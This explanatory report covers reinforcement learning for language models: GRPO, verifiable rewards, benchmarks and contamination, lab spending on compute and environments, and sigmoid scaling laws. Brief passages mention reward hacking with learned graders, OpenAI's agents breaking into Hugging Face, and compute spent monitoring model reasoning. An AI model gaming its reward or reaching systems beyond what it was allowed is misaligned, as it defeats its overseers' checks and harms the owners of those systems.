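# Reinforcement learning spending and human-level benchmark scores in language models: how the scores are reached and what they show

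## How reinforcement learning and benchmarks work

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek first pretrain these models on a huge body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Leading labs now use most of their computing power for RL and the other stages after pretraining, according to Nathan Lambert's talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026). Models have matched or passed measured human scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests used to track progress in the field.

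### Pretraining

During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next at each position in a text. An optimization program then adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the correct token. Guo, Yang and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that DeepSeek pretrained its V3-Base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that the company used 30 trillion for the larger of its two 2026 models.

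The base model is the model at the start of RL. It has often already had some supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples. DeepSeek skipped that step for R1-Zero and ran RL directly on V3-Base, which makes the effect of RL easier to isolate.

RL depends on pretraining because an RL step can only strengthen attempts that the model makes. Guo and colleagues point out that V3-Base's training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model could already generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. At the start of RL, it solved only 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, but this still gave RL some correct solutions to strengthen.

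### One step of reinforcement learning

A step starts when the training program draws tasks from a pool. For R1-Zero it drew 32 questions at a time.

The model then makes a group of attempts at each task from the same prompt (16 for R1-Zero). The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and one different token early on can change the rest of the reasoning. An attempt in mathematics is just text, but in other domains the model works inside an environment, a simulated setting with files and tools, and an attempt is a long series of commands and their results.

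Next the grader, which may be a simple program or another model, gives each attempt a score, the reward. What counts for training is how that reward compares with the rewards of the other attempts at the same task. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the version of this comparison that DeepSeek went on to use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

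$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The four successes add up to about +6.9 and the twelve failures to about −6.9, so the group sums to zero.

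More generally, if a share $p$ of the attempts succeeds, a success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Among 16 attempts, a lone success gets +3.87 and a lone failure gets −3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. This may not matter much in practice. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tried dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. All three performed about the same, which suggests that subtracting the mean matters more than the division.

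Finally, the training program updates the weights. For every token in an attempt, it calculates which change to the weights would make that token more probable and multiplies the change by the attempt's advantage, so tokens from successful attempts become more likely and tokens from failed ones less likely. Clipping limits how much credit the program gives for shifting any one probability, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. The slightly altered model then makes the attempts in the next step.

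In the basic version, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model spends a page on a wrong approach and then recovers, training reinforces the wrong approach along with the recovery. Useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, but this difference becomes clear only over many attempts, which is one reason RL needs so many. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

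Current runs use far larger steps. Xiaomi's team drew 1,568 tasks per step and made 16 attempts at each, so each update used about 25,000 attempts and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. For the larger model, generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the group mean, so the top of the fraction is always zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers add a tiny constant to the bottom of the fraction to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes no gradient, i.e. no direction in which to move the weights. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several methods related to GRPO in which a group without a correct attempt also contributes no gradient.

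So a task's difficulty has to suit the model. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is $0.98^{16}$, so about 72% of the groups on that task are wasted. With 64 attempts, 27% are. For the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build RL tasks. Several of them gave a similar minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

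*SpeechGym* (2026) describes RL for voice agents that handle tasks such as airline bookings. Under pass/fail scoring, only 16% of groups of attempts carried any learning signal. The training program discarded the other 84%, wasting the computation used to generate them. Partial credit for correct tool calls raised the share with a signal to 99.6%, because two attempts that both fail can still differ in how far they got.

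Khatri's team and Xiaomi's both filter out groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. A task the model always fails now may still become solvable later, because all tasks share the same weights and practice on nearby, easier problems can produce the first success on a hard one. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes this indirect route. Some newer methods also make use of groups in which every attempt fails. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) proposes penalizing some failed attempts more heavily than others, with the largest penalties where the model still had plausible alternatives. With the standard algorithm and a pass/fail grader, however, the model learns nothing from such a group.

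### Verifiable rewards

The quality of the grader limits how well the loop can train a model. In the older approach, RL from human feedback, the grader is a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) kept the training objective, replaced the reward model with a function that checks answers, and gave the method its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

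A reward is verifiable when a program can determine it by checking the attempt against something fixed, usually a reference answer or a set of software tests. DeepSeek's training pool for R1 included 26,000 mathematics questions, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. It also had 17,000 programming-contest problems with hidden test cases, 8,000 bug fixes from real projects with their tests, and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs, which can involve the same mathematics as questions with numerical answers, because their correctness was hard to determine.

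Such programs cost almost nothing to run and return the same score every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, adds that they are hard to game, provided they check what the developer wants. Learned graders are more vulnerable, and DeepSeek avoided them for reasoning tasks after finding them prone to reward hacking (high scores without the intended work). In R1's final RL stage, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

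This explains much of why mathematics and coding came first. Contest problems already had answer keys, and software projects already had tests. Most mathematics problems don't need an environment, since the model can solve them without tools. Speed also helped. Lambert showed figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, where the median attempt took 7 minutes in mathematics and science and 93 minutes in software engineering. In early 2025 DeepSeek said it had done little RL on software engineering because evaluation was slow. R1 solved 49.2% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, modestly more than DeepSeek-V3's 42.0%, while its AIME score was about double V3's.

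Developers have since extended graders to tasks with less clear-cut answers. A common method is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet, with the weighted total as the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards "semi-verifiable", which seems fair. But strict verification can also miss differences in quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some reflect much better engineering decisions than others. A pass/fail grader gives them all the same reward.

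### Benchmarks, human baselines and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. As in training, the model attempts the tasks and a grader scores its attempts, but the weights don't change.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves in one attempt. Since the attempts are random, a single run can be lucky, and careful evaluators average over several. Guo and colleagues sampled $k = 64$ answers to each AIME question and computed

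$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if not. So pass@1 still describes a single try, however many samples go into estimating it. (Its relative pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of $N$ attempts succeeds.) Over the course of RL, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 went from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The same model can score higher with more inference compute, the computation it uses to answer a question. Inference compute grows with the length of the reasoning and the number of attempts. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each question repeatedly and took the most common answer, its AIME score rose to 86.7% with no further training. R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer during RL, so its late scores reflect both better weights and more inference compute per answer.

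A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions, and it depends heavily on the group. DeepSeek compared R1 with people on three benchmarks. R1 beat the average of all contestants on AIME and outperformed 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the humans typically had PhD-level qualifications and could use the web, and they scored higher than R1. "Human level" therefore means something different on each benchmark. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the resources they had. Few benchmark papers report nearly that much. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images; 49 gave a human baseline, and one of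 those stated a time limit.

For tasks that involve tools, the score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Many papers call it a scaffold. One harness might give the model a command line and a file editor and let it plan, while another might take it through fixed stages of finding the fault, editing the code and ranking the candidate fixes. *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns that elaborate prompts, retries and picking the best of several attempts often heavily influence coding scores. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a study in which minor changes to the harness flipped the ranking of models.

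### One bug fix, two uses

A coding task can be built from a bug report on GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code, once somebody has fixed the bug and added tests for the fix. The task includes the text of the report, a snapshot of the code from before the fix, tests that fail on that code but should pass once the bug is fixed, and tests that already pass and should keep passing. In the coding environments that *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes, the model gets an isolated copy of the project, can run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns, and submits a solution, which is then run against the tests.

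In training, the model makes a group of attempts, the test results become advantages, and the weights change, while a benchmark averages the result with the others. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, consists of such tasks. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, the most-used subset, as 500 manually checked tasks from 12 Python projects. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used SWE-bench's script to build 2,438 training tasks.

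The two sets have to stay apart because a benchmark score is supposed to estimate how the model does on problems it hasn't met. Training on a test task reinforces the particular fix that passed its tests. After a few rounds the model may reproduce that fix without being any better at repairing software, and the score goes up all the same. Pan's team therefore took its tasks from 11 projects that SWE-bench doesn't use. The team then fine-tuned a model on 491 successful attempts by stronger models, a simpler method than RL, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. The fine-tuning data can't have handed it those answers, though contamination through pretraining text remains possible. (Sampling several attempts per task and letting a second model choose among them brought the score to 32.0%, which is inference compute again.)

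Others separate training and test data less strictly. *daVinci-Env* (2026) presents OpenSWE, a set of 45,300 training tasks that excludes the individual tasks also found in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek separated its sets by date, taking R1's mathematics questions for RL only from competitions before 2023 and testing on the 2024 AIME. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 random questions from the same pool of about 53,000 that they trained on. This shows whether the model has learned more than the individual answers, but gives little evidence of how it would do on other kinds of problems. SWE-Gym has a milder version of that limitation. Its projects are new to the model, but its tasks use SWE-bench's format, so a model trained on them has practised the kind of task it will be tested on.

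## What developers spend on reinforcement learning

To run this loop at scale, a developer pays for computing power, tasks and the environments they run in, graders, and experts who know enough law or accounting to write a task and its answer. Computing power costs far more than the rest. It also has the best public figures, although they rarely separate RL from other work.

### Compute

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to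 spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), to nearly $10 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Epoch AI's Josh You.

Most of Anthropic's first-half compute spending went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If those two categories cover nearly everything, Anthropic spent about $6 billion or a little more on research compute in six months. Epoch AI derived a figure of $4.1 billion for all of 2025 from press reports. Research compute includes pretraining, abandoned runs and small experiments, so these amounts are an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on RL compute.

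The figures for OpenAI are mostly projections. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. Research would then be a bit under 40% of the total, but the two projections come from different sources and may use different definitions.

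Smaller developers that have gone public give more detail. Epoch AI calculated from the prospectuses of two Chinese companies that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, out of total expenses of $314 million, and Z.ai spent $183 million out of $312 million in the first half of that year. Again, neither compute figure separates RL from pretraining.

The closest figure for RL spending at the largest companies is an outside estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. Lambert showed its breakdown of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute. Post-training, which includes RL, rises from 5% at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. These are shares of all the compute the two companies use, including compute for serving customers, so they don't show how the compute for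 any one model is divided. If Anthropic's own split were similar to the combined one, post-training would have cost it around $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This is a guess based on an estimate, so it indicates only the rough size of the spending.

### Environments and tasks

Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices put a task at $200 to $2,000. A task could cost $20,000, but this was rare and applied to especially complex software engineering. Simulated software costs extra, about $20,000 for a replica of an ordinary website. One interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 replica used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Coding environments often hold only one task, but they are cheap to set up because the software project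 already exists.

Labs pay roughly four to five times the normal price for exclusive use of a task. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL training. The compute would usually cost more than the task, and a badly made task would waste it. Suppose a lab can buy tasks for either $200 or $2,000 each. With compute included, they cost $2,600 and $4,400. If all the expensive tasks work, they are the better buy once more than about 41% of the cheap ones are useless. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning holds if its compute estimate is roughly right.

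The comparison also depends on how often a lab uses a task. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that labs buy website replicas once and reuse them for later models. Every new training run needs its own compute, so the purchase price becomes a smaller share of total spending with each reuse. They also report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these replicas. At $20,000 each, the replicas would cost between $4 million and $20 million, a tiny amount compared with OpenAI's compute bill.

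Developers can also produce coding tasks automatically. The SWE-rebench project started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, used a language model to work out how to install each project, and ran the tests before and after each change. This produced 21,336 usable tasks, under 5% of the starting number. Another method, SWE-smith, plants bugs in working software and keeps those that break at least one existing test. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Any developer can use public code, however, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct startups just to get private code for new environments.

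Total spending on environments is much harder to establish than prices. The news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Barber and Denain compared this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research compute and concluded that spending on compute would still be far larger, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a sum Anthropic discussed and the other is a projection for OpenAI. Still, compute would also cost more than environments at the prices above. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion buys 500,000 tasks, and training on each once would take $1.2 billion of compute by Mechanize's estimate. At $200 per task, it buys five million tasks, which would need $12 billion of compute.

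According to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese translation of a July 2026 discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, the leading labs' combined budgets for RL data would pass $10 billion in 2026. The article also reports that the best coding tasks cost more than $10,000 each, partly because an engineer can need a whole day to design one. It doesn't make clear whether the $10 billion covers RL environments alone or training data more broadly. If the estimate is about right, labs spend much more on tasks relative to compute than the earlier comparison of $1 billion with $19 billion suggested. They still spend several times more on compute, and OpenAI alone plans to spend $50 billion on it. It isn't public whether Anthropic went on to spend its $1 billion.

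Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new vendor's first customer, probably to turn environments into a commodity and push prices down. They think OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams make many of the purchases.

### Graders and expert labour

Model graders, unlike simple answer-checking programs, need a good deal of compute, and Lambert notes that modern environments rely heavily on them. He also counts the newer expense of software that watches models for misbehaviour during training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI said that monitoring its models' reasoning took about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Published runs from smaller developers therefore leave out part of what the largest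 labs spend on RL.

People still write most of the rubrics that model graders use. Kourabi and Patel report that labs hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through contracting firms such as Surge, Mercor and Handshake, usually for at least three months. These experts design tasks, write the expected solutions, decide what should earn a reward, and sometimes grade the model's answers. When a vendor employs the experts, the price of its tasks already includes their pay, so adding that pay separately would count it twice.

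The contracting firms' revenues give a rough idea of the market's size. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's at close to $1 billion a year. Investors expect rapid growth. According to 钛媒体's October 2026 article on the trade, *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, AfterQuery, a young supplier of training data, was valued at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion by September. But these firms also sell ordinary labelled data and human ratings, so their revenue overstates spending on RL. A Forbes estimate that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms has the same problem. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that there is no separate estimate for RL environments.

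Vendors' revenue excludes some of the labour, which labs pay for through their own payrolls. OpenAI is building its own human-data team, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs in general were doing substantially more of this work in-house. This saves the labs the vendor's profit margin and keeps their training priorities secret.

### RL's share of training compute

The usual measure for an individual model is RL compute as a percentage of the compute used to pretrain the base model. A few developers have disclosed enough to calculate this percentage, and others have made public claims about it. For the rest, there are only outside estimates, such as those by Kourabi and Patel and by Epoch AI in a 2025 analysis.

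| Model | RL as a share of pretraining compute | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft, 2025) | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from the number of training steps |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia, 2025) | Under 1% | Epoch AI's calculation from disclosed chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 3.75% | Disclosed chip-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) | Probably under 5%, for all post-training | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
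| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | Close to 100% | A chart by the company |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor, 2026) | Over 100%, for all post-training | A statement by the company |

The figure for R1-Zero comes from Khatri and colleagues, who compared about 100,000 chip-hours of RL with the chip-hours DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil had earlier given a much higher estimate for its sister model R1, putting its RL at about 2 trillion generated tokens, $1 million and 20% of pretraining compute. The two models' training differed, but DeepSeek's disclosures make Erdil's estimate look far too high. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, which would have had to average nearly 380,000 tokens each to reach 2 trillion. Outside estimates can therefore be very wrong, even for a developer as open as DeepSeek.

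The very low shares for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra don't include the RL that other developers did and these models benefited from. Before RL, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Models trained this way can score well after very little RL of their own, so a good benchmark score doesn't show how much RL a developer did.

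OpenAI has disclosed the ratio between two models' training compute, but not the amounts. When it announced o3, four months after releasing its first reasoning model, o1, it showed a chart on which o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters didn't explain what the axis measured. Epoch AI argued that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that were all its training. The chart doesn't show how RL compute compares with pretraining compute, so the tenfold rise could have taken RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, or from 10% to 100%.

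In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working to scale spending up to hundreds of millions and billions. Six months later, xAI's chart for Grok 4 showed RL compute close to pretraining compute. In early 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said it had used more compute on Composer 1.5's post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model.

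The ratio in Cursor's statement also depends on the base model, since a given amount of RL is a larger share of pretraining compute when the base model took less compute to pretrain. Developers also scaled up at different speeds. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. They thought Google had scaled up post-training for Gemini 3 but still did little compared with other labs.

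### Why the largest developers' shares are unknown

Developers that withhold their RL spending do so mainly because competitors could learn a lot about what works from how much RL a lab does, and on what. Those that publish full costs, as Xiaomi did for its $2.6 million MiMo-V2.6 run, mostly also release their models' weights.

To publish RL's share of a model's training cost, a developer would have to decide how to count pretraining. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so it paid for that pretraining once and for RL repeatedly. Charging the full pretraining cost to each model would give a much smaller RL share than dividing it among them.

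RL spending is just as hard to delimit. Labs feed successful attempts from RL into later rounds of supervised training, so one model's RL also improves the next model's starting point. Lambert describes a method that spread in 2026, in which a developer trains several specialist models with RL and then trains a single final model to imitate them. Whether to count the specialists' RL as part of the final model's is a matter of definition, as is whether to count experiments. Epoch AI warned that a developer may have to run many parallel tests of problems and reward models, and that these could cost far more than the main run. A lab could therefore spend most of its research compute on RL even if the RL run behind its released model was fairly small.

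### Epoch AI's 2025 forecast

The tenfold jump from o1 to o3 led Epoch AI to forecast in 2025 that growth in RL compute would soon have to slow. RL compute seemed to be growing tenfold every few months, while total training compute grew about fourfold a year. Once RL compute caught up with the largest training budgets, perhaps within a year, it could grow no faster than they did.

The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times (2.2 factors of ten) the 6 × 10²³ that Erdil estimated for R1's RL. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. Erdil's estimate was probably too high. R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% of pretraining compute, or roughly 10²³ operations, and starting from that figure would add only two to four months to the forecast.

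RL compute caught up with pretraining compute about when Epoch AI expected, at least at some companies. The claims about Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 fit the forecast, as does SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training took several times as much compute as pretraining by late 2026. Google and Alibaba were apparently well behind.

The slowdown is harder to check because no leading developer has published RL compute for a series of models since o3. Company-wide estimates do suggest that growth will have to slow. Post-training's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute rose elevenfold in under three years, or about 2.4-fold a year, to reach 55%. By You's figures, total compute spending grew about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Combining these rates gives growth in post-training spending of roughly seven- to tenfold a year. The share can't double again, so RL spending will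 soon be able to grow only about as fast as the whole compute budget. A lab could still enlarge its biggest RL run for a while by cutting back on experiments.

Epoch AI also suggested that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL had caught up. It was less sure of this, because better data and algorithms might account for much of the progress so far.

The total budget may also run into a limit. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the world supply. If their combined share started at 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting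 from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

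## How scores rise with training compute and cross a human score

How much RL spending raises a model's score depends on how far training has already gone. Early in a run, a little compute can add many points. Later, each point takes more compute, and eventually the same kind of training adds almost nothing. If the model's score levels off below a human score, spending more on this training won't close the gap.

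In *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Wolfe contrasts these curves with the scaling laws for pretraining. To fit a pretraining law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then relate each model's training compute to its error in predicting the next token. In early work, this error fell smoothly over eight orders of magnitude of compute. To fit an RL law, researchers usually follow one model through a single run and track the share of problems it solves. Wolfe finds RL laws informative but "much messier and bespoke".

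### The sigmoid law

Later studies mostly start from the formula that Khatri and colleagues proposed in 2025:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the model's pass rate after RL compute $C$, which the team measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit.

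$C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, or $(A - R_0)/2$. A larger exponent $B$ makes the score climb more steeply. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is 81 times if $B$ is 1 and 9 times if $B$ is 2. $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ affect how quickly the score rises but not the limit it approaches, which is $A$.

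Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve. It has to level off eventually because it can't exceed 100%. The way the model learns probably contributes to the shape too. Under pass/fail grading, the model learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures, and these are rare when it fails or solves almost everything.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the sigmoid shape from a simplified model of training, in which the language model picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Once it carries out the valid strategies as well as it ever will, further training only makes it pick them more often. The score is then very close to a sigmoid over a limited range of compute. The proof assumes a single training problem, so it makes the shape plausible but does not show that real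 runs must follow it.

### Testing the law

Khatri and colleagues' study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A typical run used 64 GPUs to generate attempts and 16 to update the weights. Every 100 steps, the team tested the model on the 1,000 held-back problems, with 16 attempts at each.

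They first varied one design choice at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and ran the stable variants for longer. Then they combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed its components one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours.

To fit a curve, the researchers tried each ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with 100 values of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and looked for the best $B$ for each pair. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because the score rises quickly then and doesn't yet follow the sigmoid. Three separate runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so they treated 0.02 as the margin of error.

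For the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the other 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645. The test was fairly mild because the score barely moved in the second half. According to the fitted values, the model had made about 93% of the total gain to that ceiling by the halfway point and about 98% by the end. The forecast also covered only a doubling of compute, far less than the range of the pretraining laws.

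The choice of formula still affected the predicted ceiling. When the team fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the same first half, the predicted ceiling was 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered this to 0.74, but the score actually levelled off near 0.65. Both power-law fits therefore implied that the run could eventually reach 0.70, which the sigmoid correctly ruled out.

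### Which choices change the ceiling and which change the speed

Different training methods had different ceilings. Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with recipes modelled on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little compute did worse with more, so a developer who chooses a method from short runs without fitting a curve can choose the wrong one.

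Many popular adjustments mainly changed how fast scores rose. These included how to average the update over tokens and attempts, how to normalize the advantages, and whether to penalize long answers. When the team removed components one at a time from the finished recipe, the ceilings stayed within the margin of error of one another. For example, restoring an older update rule left the ceiling about the same but lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77.

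The fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team reduced rounding errors in training. In a big RL run, one program generates the attempts and another updates the weights. Both calculate the probability of every token, but they round differently and get slightly different answers. The update rule uses the ratio of the two probabilities, so rounding errors distort the learning signal. The mismatch is worst in the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into token probabilities, so the team had both programs do that layer's arithmetic with 32-bit numbers.

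A model with a ceiling of 0.52 would never reach a human score of 0.55, but this fix would have put that score within reach without new data or a larger model. So the base model alone doesn't determine the ceiling, and a flat curve may only mean that something is wrong in the training software.

In the finished ScaleRL recipe, whose update rule is less sensitive to such errors, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but did help a larger one. The 0.52 and 0.61 figures are less certain than the ceiling of the largest run because they come from much shorter runs. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a run with the fix stayed stable only to about 6,000.

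### The compute needed to reach a human score

The sigmoid law can be turned around to give the compute at which a model reaches a human score $h$. Setting $R(C) = h$ and rearranging gives

$$1 + \left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^B = \frac{A - R_0}{h - R_0}.$$

Subtracting 1 from both sides leaves $(A - h)/(h - R_0)$ on the right, and solving for $C$ gives

$$C = C_{\text{mid}} \left(\frac{h - R_0}{A - h}\right)^{1/B}.$$

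The fraction is the distance from the starting score to the human score $h$, divided by the distance from $h$ to the ceiling. As $h$ gets closer to the ceiling, the denominator shrinks and the compute grows.

The formula holds only if $h$ lies between $R_0$ and $A$. If $h$ is below $R_0$, the model had passed the human score before this RL began. If $h$ is at or above $A$, no amount of compute will raise the model's score to $h$.

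Take an invented model that starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.80, with $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}000$ GPU-hours.

- To reach a human score of 0.65, it needs $10{,}000 \times 0.45/0.15 = 30{,}000$ GPU-hours.
- To reach 0.75, it needs $10{,}000 \times 0.55/0.05 = 110{,}000$ GPU-hours.
- It never reaches 0.85. The bottom of the fraction is −0.05, and the formula gives a negative amount of compute, which is meaningless.

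The first 45 percentage points take 30,000 GPU-hours and the next 10 take another 80,000. With a faster method ($B = 2$), the model would reach 0.65 after about 17,000 GPU-hours and 0.75 after about 33,000, but it would still not reach 0.85.

When the human score is close to the ceiling, a small error in the ceiling can greatly change the estimate of the compute needed. If the ceiling in this example is uncertain by 0.02, the margin that Khatri's team found, reaching 0.75 could take anywhere from 79,000 to 183,000 GPU-hours. For a human score of 0.79, the best estimate would be 590,000 GPU-hours, but if the ceiling is really 0.78, the model will never reach that score. The human score also has a margin of error, which makes such close cases even harder to predict.

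### What can raise the ceiling

A developer whose model's score is levelling off below a human score has to change something other than the amount of compute to reach it. Khatri and colleagues fitted separate curves for several such changes. The last column of the table is calculated from their fitted values.

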